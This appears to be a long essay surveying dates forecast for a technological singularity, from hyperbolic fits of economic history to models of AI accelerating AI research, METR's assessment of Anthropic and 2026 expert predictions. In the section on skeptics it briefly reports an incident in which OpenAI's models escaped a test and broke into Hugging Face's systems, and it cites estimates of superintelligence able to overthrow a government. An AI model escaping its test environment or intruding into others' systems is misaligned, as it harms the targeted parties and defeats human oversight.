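Johansen and Sornette fitted similar curves to population and world output since the year 0, and to stock market indices. A simple curve put the singularity in 2078 for population and 2068 for the Dow Jones index of American shares. They then added oscillations that get faster as the date approaches. The best fit for population moved to 2056, with a second solution at 2079. They refitted the curve with a few data points added or removed, and settled on 2052, give or take ten years. That range excludes one fit that used data only up to 1970 and did not match the others. For the Dow, they discarded most of the possible fits because the parameters looked wrong, and got 2053. The same curve predicted that the Dow would reach 36,000 to 40,000 by 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The index first closed above 40,000 in May 2024.

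A related method uses only the dates of historical events. If each interval between turning points is shorter than the last by the same factor, the intervals add up to a finite total, and the turning points converge on a particular date. The Snooks-Panov curve, named after the economic historian Graeme Snooks and the physicist Alexander Panov, applies this to the major transitions in the history of life and civilization. Published versions converge in the first half of this century. Johansen and Sornette describe a similar exercise with 14 economic crises, from the Neolithic to 1975, in which the time left until the singularity shrinks by a factor of 1.32 from one crisis to the next. It converges on 2080, give or take thirty years. By that rule, the next crises fall around 2000, 2020 and 2034. The dot-com crash and the pandemic could count as hits, but the rule misses the 2008 financial crisis.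 Like Kurzweil's milestones, these lists are biased toward recent events.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks a sequence of exponentials describes economic history better than a hyperbola. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998, revised in 2000) fitted both to 54 estimates of world output going back to two million BC. The best hyperbola became infinite in 2004 and had an average error of 10%, compared with 1.7% for a combination of three exponentials. The exponentials represented hunting, with output doubling every 224,000 years; farming, every 909 years; and industry, every 6.3 years.

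Each new growth mode had cut the doubling time by a factor of roughly 150 to 240. Another cut of that size would reduce it from 6.3 years to about two weeks. The timing is much less certain. If industry lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give dates between 2067 and 2120. These estimates rest on three earlier transitions, and for the first, Hanson had to compare human output with animal brain size. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson writes that the data "weakly" suggest a new mode within a century.

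In Hanson's model, industry overtakes farming in 2020, and the growth rate on that date should be the average of the two modes' rates, about 5.5% a year. At that rate, the world economy would double in 12 or 13 years. The last doubling in Roodman's data took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

Roodman's own attempt is the most careful of these. He noticed that earlier curve-fitters treated history as a smooth path with errors added, although a plague or a lucky invention changes the growth that follows, so he built random shocks into the growth itself. Without the shocks and a small term for depreciation, the growth rate in his model is proportional to output raised to the power 0.55, so a = 1.55, and each doubling of output raises the growth rate by almost half. He simulated thousands of histories starting in 10,000 BCE, and actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of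 the simulations.

He had hoped that randomness would make the infinity avoidable. Instead, the median date for reaching it was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the probability of never reaching it was about 1 in 10⁶⁹. That probability holds only if the formula is right, which is the main thing in doubt. When he fitted the same model to population alone, the median date was 2175.

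### How well history fixes the date

The early data are thin. Roodman's preferred series has 36 points for twelve thousand years, and the first two are five thousand years apart. Output in 10,000 BCE is a guessed population of four million multiplied by $400 per person, the assumed cost of staying alive. Until about 1800, most of the estimated growth in output is estimated growth in population. So Johansen and Sornette are partly comparing the population figures with themselves when they find it remarkable that population and output give the same date.

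Errors in the ancient figures affect Roodman's forecast less than recent data do. When he scaled his data up and down by the estimated error for each period, the date only moved to 2043 or 2050. When he stopped the series in 2000, the median date was 2031. Adding nineteen more years of data delayed it by sixteen years, to 2047, as expected when growth fails to accelerate.

The date also depends on which period is extrapolated and how the curve is fitted. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* calculated when growth would have become infinite if the trend of a given period had continued. The trend from 0 to 500 CE gives a date between 1700 and 2000, the trend from 500 to 1000 gives about 2100, and the trend from 1300 to 1950 gives the late twentieth century. *End of the world in 2026?*, which lets readers adjust von Foerster's curve, notes that a doomsday around 2100 also fits his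 data reasonably well.

The trend has changed since the 1960s. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output took. The first after the year 0 took a thousand years, and the one that ended in 1975 took fifteen. The next took twenty, and the one after that took even longer. Roodman's fitted curve implies growth of over 6% a year by 2019, but average growth since 2000 was under 4%. His model also underestimates nineteenth-century growth, so the industrial revolution looks more like a break from the earlier trend than a fluctuation around a smooth curve.

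Johansen and Sornette explained the slowdown by arguing that friction in real systems rounds off a singularity before it arrives, just as a coin spinning down on a table whirls faster and faster and then stops. Population growth began to slow about 80 years before their date, a gap equal to only 4% of the two thousand years they studied. But if both acceleration and slowdown count as signs of an approaching singularity, it is hard to say what could count against the theory.

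### What an infinite value could mean

No population or economy can be infinite, so a hyperbolic formula must fail by the date at which it reaches infinity. It may fail much earlier, as von Foerster's did, and it doesn't show what will follow. Johansen and Sornette expected "an abrupt transition to a new regime", and the possibilities they considered included ecological collapse, a society that values knowledge over goods, and the colonisation of other planets.

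Roodman points out that the basic model assumes every discovery spreads around the world instantly. Real inventions take time to spread, which is enough to rule out infinite output, though output could still become enormous. The economist Robert Solow joked that it is one thing for a quantity to pass any limit eventually and another for it to do so "before Christmas". The basic model also leaves out natural resources. When Roodman added a stock of resources that the economy depletes, simulated output shot upward as before and then crashed to almost nothing. The same long acceleration can therefore precede either a boom or a collapse, and he takes the infinities as a sign that the human economy is unstable.

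### Whether AI could restart the loop

People who still take these curves seriously mostly accept that growth stopped following them because birth rates fell. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues that, because new ideas get harder to find, growth can accelerate only if more output leads to more people. It did for most of history, but it no longer does. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) uses the same change to explain why income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, after millennia in which the growth of world output accelerated. He then asks whether AI could bring growth above 30% a year by 2100.

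AI could restore the feedback between wealth and growth. If programs can do the work of people, a richer world can buy more of them, they can produce more ideas and goods, and the proceeds can pay for more programs. Roodman calls AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion.

In Johansen and Sornette's equations, new knowledge depends on existing knowledge raised to the power θ and on capital, such as machines, raised to the power β. If the population is fixed, growth reaches a singularity only if θ + β is more than 1. With made-up values of θ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the sum is 0.8, which is too low. If machines start doing much of the research and β rises to 0.6, the sum becomes 1.1, which is enough for a singularity.

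But θ may be far lower than that. Roodman adapts a study of American research since 1930 and gets a strongly negative θ, meaning that each advance makes the next one much harder. No realistic β would make up for that in this model. Roodman's own model can explode even with a negative θ, because output also funds more of every other input, including workers. So it matters a great deal whether AI only helps with research or can replace workers throughout the economy.

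Even if AI restores the feedback loop, historical growth curves don't show when that will happen. Roodman's date of 2047 comes from a twelve-thousand-year trend in which more output produced more people. That trend doesn't indicate when programs will be able to replace those people, which depends on progress in AI, including how far AI speeds up its own development.

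## Dates taken from AI that speeds up AI research

Some forecasters model the work inside an AI company instead of relying on economic history. Its researchers use AI to write code, run experiments and look for better ways to train AI, and each better AI then does more of the research. This is a version of Good's intelligence explosion that can start before any machine is ultraintelligent, as soon as AI is useful to the people building the next one. A forecaster who can estimate how strong this feedback is and how much of the work AI already does can calculate when AI will do the rest.

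### How strong the feedback has to be

AI software improves when researchers find ways to get the same capability from less computing power. Let r be the number of times the software level doubles each time the total research effort behind it doubles.

Suppose r is 2. One doubling of effort then buys two doublings of software, so a single doubling of software needs total effort to grow by a factor of √2, or 1.41. Each doubling therefore takes 1.41 times as much work as the one before, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that the work it gets through in a month is proportional to the software level. After each doubling it works twice as fast. A job 1.41 times as large, at twice the speed, takes 0.71 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes eight and a half months, the third takes six, and the total is

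1 + 0.71 + 0.50 + 0.35 + … = 1/(1 − 0.71) ≈ 3.4 years

For any r, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

| r | Work needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time needed, compared with the last | Time for endless doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | No limit |
| 0.83 | 2.3 times | 1.15 times | No limit |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | No limit |
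| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 0.89 times | 9.2 years |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 3.4 years |
| 3 | 1.26 times | 0.63 times | 2.7 years |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1, stays exponential if r is exactly 1, and slows down if r is below 1. This is the hyperbolic equation from economic growth again, with a = 2 − 1/r, and its infinity is as unrealistic as von Foerster's infinite population. But the loop can matter far short of infinity. With r = 2, software would be 64 times as efficient after three years, compared with 8 times if it kept doubling once a year.

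### Estimates of r

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated r for several kinds of software. Their best data was for computer chess, where they estimated r at about 0.83. The 90% intervals for the other fields were very wide: 0.8 to 2.4 for computer vision, 0.5 to 3.7 for reinforcement learning, 0.2 to 3.1 for linear programming, and 1.3 to 6.9 for SAT solvers (programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once). Only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews these results and concludes that explosive growth is plausible but unproven, and that developers should prepare for it.

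*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates r for AI itself with a shortcut. When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The paper uses an estimate that efficiency triples every year. Staff numbers and the computing power used for experiments also roughly triple every year, so r is about 1, which is the threshold. The paper also lists a newer estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would make r about 2.1. The shortcut may overestimate r, since Erdil and colleagues found that it probably does so substantially for chess.

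Even a precise estimate of r for past research might not apply to an automated laboratory. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that existing estimates measure how efficiently companies can train a model of given ability, while the size of an automated workforce depends on how efficiently they can run one. The estimates also come from years when companies were greatly expanding their supply of chips. Some inventions, such as the transformer design behind modern language models, bring large gains with a lot of computing power but rather small ones with little. If chip purchases made past software gains possible, r would be lower for a company whose supply of chips had stopped growing.

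### What could stall the loop

The value of r already allows for ideas getting harder to find, but it doesn't allow for shortages of anything else that research needs.

A shortage of people could also limit how much AI speeds up research. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the last tenth at their old speed, research would go only ten times as fast, however good the AI became. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that all have to get done, some of which only people can do. More efficient AI gets more work out of each chip, but the human tasks still limit the pace of research. More capable AI also reduces the number of those tasks, so an explosion depends partly on how quickly AI becomes able to do them.

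Progress can also stall because AI is good at improving only some parts of the system. Suppose training a model has two stages that cost the same, and AI makes one of them cheaper. Even if that stage becomes free, the total cost only halves. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates for a while and then fades.

The longest-running dispute is about computing power. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and better software doesn't give them more chips. People who expect an explosion reply that cleverer researchers need fewer and smaller tests. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily a company can replace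 computing power with thinking. If σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for a fixed supply of chips, and an explosion is possible when r is above 1. If σ is below 1, the supply of chips caps useful research effort. An explosion would then require ideas to get *easier* to find as software improves, in which case human researchers could have set one off by themselves.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies responded to prices. As computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries, companies bought so much more of it per employee that σ came out at 2.58, well within the range that allows an explosion. They also made a second estimate, which assumed that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the newest models. On that assumption, experiments have become more expensive, because models have grown faster than chip prices have fallen. The companies kept paying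 for them anyway, as buyers do with something they can't replace, and σ came out at −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

The same 27 data points support both sides, and the dispute is about whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. The data are also rough. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing and assumed that it was always a third of training computing. An Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that OpenAI used nine times as much computing power for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. The error wouldn't change σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but it could if the ratio shifted over the years.

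Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each improvement in AI helps research overall, which avoids having to identify the bottleneck. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. On their figures, each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. With r = 1, the loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points also double research effort, which takes a gain of about 15% per point. Between February 2025 and mid-2026, Anthropic's public models gained 16 points, and its engineers said in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. Even if they are right, the gain is only 9% per point.

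They conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger. The first part of that conclusion depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows. If it grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, and nothing else in the calculation changes, the threshold falls below 8% and the loop is already self-sustaining. On the other hand, the engineers probably overestimated how much AI helps them.

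### From *AI 2027* to the AI Futures Model

The best-known date from this kind of reasoning is in the title of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. The group, now called the AI Futures Project, later built a simulation, the AI Futures Model, and revises its forecasts every few months. They use these milestones:

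- An **Automated Coder** is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
- A **superhuman AI researcher** does for research what the Automated Coder does for programming. A company would choose it over the best human researchers in the world working without AI.
- A **top-expert-dominating AI** is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. This is the group's stricter version of AGI, and superintelligence comes after it.

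The model first estimates how much "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) an Automated Coder would need. It then simulates how quickly companies will reach that amount, given that AI speeds up research along the way.

When the group published the model in December 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was late 2029 and that of Eli Lifland, another forecaster, was early 2032, both much later than in the scenario. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved to mid-2028 and Lifland to mid-2030. Both had previously assumed that METR's time horizons double every five and a half months. New models had followed a faster trend, so Kokotajlo now assumed four months and Lifland four and a half. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by one of those models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and decided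 that an Automated Coder would need to complete tasks that take a person one year, instead of three, with 80% reliability. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

Time horizons are a weak basis for these dates. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR put Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. That range spans nearly four doublings, or about fifteen months of progress at Kokotajlo's rate. It is also unknown what time horizon an Automated Coder would need. A simpler, eight-parameter model based on the same approach, published in METR's *Notes* in February 2026, predicts 99% automation of AI research around 2032.

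In August the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two more ways of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which the group prefers, uses the "uplift" from AI, meaning how many times faster it makes programmers. A simple version of the uplift method uses three of Kokotajlo's estimates: uplift was 2 in August, the part above 1 doubled every five months, and an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If uplift in August was really 1.2, the top of the range that METR had found in a study of programmers, the date moves to the spring of 2029.

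Kokotajlo's overall median moved to November 2027 and Lifland's to January 2030. The group described this as a small change and was encouraged that all three methods gave similar dates. They had also compared events with *AI 2027* again and found the world moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, up from about 65% in the spring. But the forecast ranges were very wide. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. All these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as they technically can.

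| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | (First version of the model) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Time horizons growing faster than assumed |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Coding uplift and revenue as new inputs |
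| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The last row is for a harder milestone than the others, so the change in November was larger than it looks. In August, Lifland expected even automated *coding* to take until 2030.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on its use of computing power and about fifteen interviews with staff. On METR's main measure, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR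 would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but stressed that this share was very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also warned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

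Anthropic's staff gave much higher numbers in informal polls, estimating that the newest internal model made them up to twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered quickly and because speeding up each employee doesn't speed up the company by the same amount. If the staff were even roughly right, most of the gain didn't lead to faster progress on the models, perhaps because experiments had to wait for chips.

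METR looked for such bottlenecks and found none likely to prevent further progress in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about them several times during the work and wasn't confident. This evidence could help settle the dispute that Whitfill and Wu couldn't resolve from outside, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of it. Their agreement let the company remove anything from the roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable justification, but readers still have to take METR's word for its conclusions.

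A doubled pace is good evidence that the loop exists, but it doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. A self-sustaining acceleration would continue even if the company stopped adding chips and staff, and Anthropic's computing power was still growing throughout. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows mathematically that more productive research can speed up progress without bringing it closer to the point where improvements start to compound. In the same model, if companies learn from one another's improvements, the industry as a whole can pass that point while every company in it is still below it.

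### Why the forecasts jumped to 2027

Five days after METR published, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down a lot. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that a top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. They calculated from METR's figures that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

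They checked the new date in several ways:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgment about which experiments are worth running, gave July or September 2027.
- Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI carries out gave late 2027. Anthropic's figures, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports, show Claude leading 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and doing none of it fully autonomously.
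- Extending staff estimates of their own productivity gave mid-2028.
- Keeping only the simulations in the AI Futures Model that matched a speed-up of 1.7 in November gave a median of February 2027. Requiring them to match a lower estimate for May as well made the date later.

These methods agree fairly well, but much of their input comes from one company, and two of them extend trends that are less than a year old. The fourth method depends directly on METR's central estimate of a doubling. Taking 80% of that in multiplicative terms gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7. At the bottom of METR's range, the same calculation gives 1.3^0.8, or about 1.2, which would have surprised very few people. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. At the top of the range, the calculation gives 2.4, which would make 2027 look late.

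The forecasters said they had published quickly because of the urgency and might have made modelling errors. They had not worked out why their model had been so wrong in August. That is a reason not to treat the new date as accurate to the month, although the old model was wrong because it predicted too little progress.

### What OpenAI's agents can do

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built what it called an automated research intern. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes it as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Agents still rarely did high-level planning.

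OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents finish the tasks researchers give them. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor a training run, 35% of attempts to launch one, and 25% of attempts to write the code that runs finished models.

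Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which jobs to delegate, as OpenAI warned. The rates also leave out work that nobody delegates to an agent, including most of the thinking. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), the researchers who did the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights. These are only a few recollections, but they concern the part of research that people would otherwise expect to slow the loop for longest.

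So far, the effect on OpenAI's models looks much smaller than at Anthropic. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch index, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the period since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher, though the comparison with Anthropic isn't exact because the two companies chose different baselines. Even so, a forecaster who had seen only OpenAI's figures would have had little reason to move a date by two years.

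Both r and the compute dispute depend on how much an extra chip or researcher adds to progress, which success rates and benchmark scores don't measure. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give some teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power and see how far each team gets. Since that would be expensive, they also propose asking managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. OpenAI has asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its people to keep their coding agents for three months.

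## What company leaders, forecasters and experts predict in 2026

The AI Futures Project based its 2027 date partly on a simulation, but most of the dates that reach investors and ministers come from essays, interviews and surveys. In 2026 these ranged from "already here" to the middle of the century. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "powerful AI" could be one or two years away. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that he has changed his mind and now expects superintelligence by 2030. The experts' median date for AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) was 2050.

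| Who | Event | Date or probability | When | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | The singularity | Already here | January and July 2026 | AI break-ins and solved mathematics problems (July) |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | A "larval" form of recursive self-improvement | Already here | June 2025 | AI helping people build better AI |
| Sam Altman | The singularity | Already here | July 2026 | The same loop, now stronger |
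| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | 2026 | Company target |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | AI that can build a billion-dollar company, even briefly | Already here | March 2026 | AI agents that launch apps |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AGI | Around 2030, perhaps sooner | May 2026 | AI agents starting to work |
| Demis Hassabis | AGI | 2028 or 2029 | October 2026 | Further progress with agents |
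| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields | Perhaps in 1–2 years, very probably in the next few | Early 2026 | Scaling trends, and AI writing Anthropic's code |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Full automation of AI research | Slightly better than even odds in 2027 | November 2026 | Modelling and recent speed-ups |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | November 2026 | AI's progress in mathematics |
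| Ege Erdil, Google DeepMind | Full automation | Median 2040 | November 2026 | Doubts that software alone can feed an explosion |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | AGI, in every desk job and at a reasonable price | Median 2050 | April–May 2026 | Individual judgment |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters | The same | Median 2047 | April–May 2026 | Individual judgment |
| Anthropic staff | AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 91% say by 2030 | August 2026 | Individual judgment |
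| US adults | The same | 39% say by 2030 | August 2026 | Individual judgment |
| Gary Marcus | Superintelligence | Most likely not this decade | July 2026 | What current AI can't do |

Hardly any two of these people are predicting the same event, and that accounts for a good part of the spread.

### The people who say it has happened

Huang's claim that AGI has been achieved rests on an unusually low bar. Jacobs (2026), in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*, reports that the podcaster Lex Fridman had defined AGI as a system that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang said "I think it's now", and added that Fridman had not required the company to last. His example was an AI agent that launches a hit app that people abandon after a couple of months. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at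 zero, so by his own account AI could not yet do his job.

Altman's claim rests on a process, the feedback between AI and the people who use it to build more AI, according to Mullick (2026) in *Sam Altman says AI has entered 'singularity' era*. Altman had written much the same a year earlier in his essay "The Gentle Singularity".

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, doubted that even Altman thought the threshold had been passed. As Shivam reports, Russell pointed to Altman's own timetable, in which AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, then still twenty months away. This argument works well against anyone who means Good's self-improving machine, but less well against Altman, who can reply that this is the start of a process. Bostrom saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but thought current systems fell short because they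 don't keep learning after training.

The economist Ajay Agrawal objected that AI systems don't want anything and get all their purposes from people. His objection matters for who controls AI, but not much for when a singularity might happen, because Good's loop could run on machines that want nothing, as long as somebody tells them to design a better machine.

Marcus had the longest list of reasons. Companies that boasted of replacing staff with AI were quietly hiring people again. The age of abundance that Musk keeps promising had not arrived. People could still switch the systems off, and in his view mainly greed stopped them. Nor was he impressed by the incident in July in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A person at OpenAI had started that test with the ordinary safeguards off, and he thought a physical firewall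 would have prevented the break-in. (Barrat drew the opposite conclusion from the same incident, telling Business Insider that AI had already "slipped from our control".)

In a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, Marcus had also named ten things that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do. By his count, current AI could do no more than two. He expects superintelligence eventually, but he doubts that any single moment will mark the singularity, because intelligence has many parts that improve at different speeds.

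He makes a convincing case that the singularity had not arrived by July 2026, but it is less convincing as a forecast for the rest of the decade. Rehiring shows what the AI of the previous year or so couldn't do at an acceptable price, and a score of two out of ten is little help in predicting the next score without knowing how fast it is rising. Within about three months of his post, AI had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, each of which carries a million-dollar prize.

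### Why the dates moved closer

Amodei's definition of "powerful AI" is demanding. The system would be smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields and work alone for days or weeks at a time, and a company could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

He has two reasons for thinking it is close. The first is that AI has improved smoothly for a decade as companies added computing power and training tasks. Three years before he wrote, models struggled with primary-school arithmetic, and by the time he wrote, they were making progress on unsolved problems. If this improvement continues, he argues, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. The second reason is the feedback loop inside Anthropic, which he thinks may be only one or two years from the point where one generation of AI builds the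 next by itself.

The smooth trend covers only the cognitive skills that Anthropic is "able to measure", and jobs need other skills too. Extrapolating the trend can show when AI will pass the existing tests, but not how much work will remain after that. Amodei sees only a "decent chance" that powerful AI will arrive in one to two years, and says it could take considerably longer.

Hassabis has revised his forecast more than Amodei has. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) lists his estimates: five to ten years in December 2025, around 2030 or sooner in May, and two to three years in October. In ten months he therefore brought his earliest date forward by about two years and his latest by about six. His forecast assumes that researchers will solve continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning in time, all of which he had named as unsolved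 problems in April. He also uses "singularity" loosely. When he told an audience in May that humanity was in the foothills of the singularity, he meant "the era that we're in", as he explained to Semafor in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*.

Patel's change of mind is more informative because he explained his reasons and had previously expected slower progress. He said on the Limitless Podcast in 2025 that there was a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. Earlier in 2026 he would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now thinks that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and that the resulting acceleration will then lead it to surpass the best experts in every other field.

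Progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. By 2025 they could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one of them solved the Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord had pointed out that there was very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel responds that AI solved the problem without those abilities, and he thinks AI research needs them even less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a long list of settled conjectures is of limited use to them, whereas an AI company mostly wants a method that trains a better model, whether or not anyone knows why it works. He adds that researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier because its main components already existed, and that AI is now good at finding and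 combining such components.

A computer can check a proof with very little computation, while checking a training recipe can take thousands of chips for weeks. Patel's analogy therefore holds only if small experiments can substitute for large ones, and Whitfill and Wu could not determine whether they can.

Some of the recent agreement on near dates is also less independent than it looks. Patel and the AI Futures Project both rely on METR's assessment of Anthropic, and Patel wrote much of his essay with help from Thomas Larsen, who worked on *AI 2027*. The dates have not always moved in one direction, either. In December 2025 the AI Futures model forecast superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns*. Eleven months later Kokotajlo expected it in 2027, and the date could presumably move later again.

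Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 was once extreme. That date is now later than OpenAI's target for an automated researcher and the earliest dates given by Amodei and Hassabis, but it would still be a very early guess among the Forecasting Research Institute's experts.

### How far apart the forecasters really are

Erdil, who earlier helped estimate how strongly AI software feeds back on itself, debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast in late November. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, found that they agreed on much more than he had expected, although their median dates are far apart. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that a fixed stock of chips and data will be enough for an intelligence explosion in the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

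Erdil's median of 2040 is consistent with a one-in-five chance of superintelligence by 2029, because a median doesn't show how much probability lies well before it. Both men thought either probability was high enough to require a serious plan. A government that heard only the 2040 median would probably conclude it had fourteen years to prepare.

Paul Christiano's forecast is less dramatic than Kokotajlo's, but he is no less worried. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and used to lead safety work at the US government's main AI agency (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. He wants companies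 to slow down even though he thinks such a system probably won't arrive that soon.

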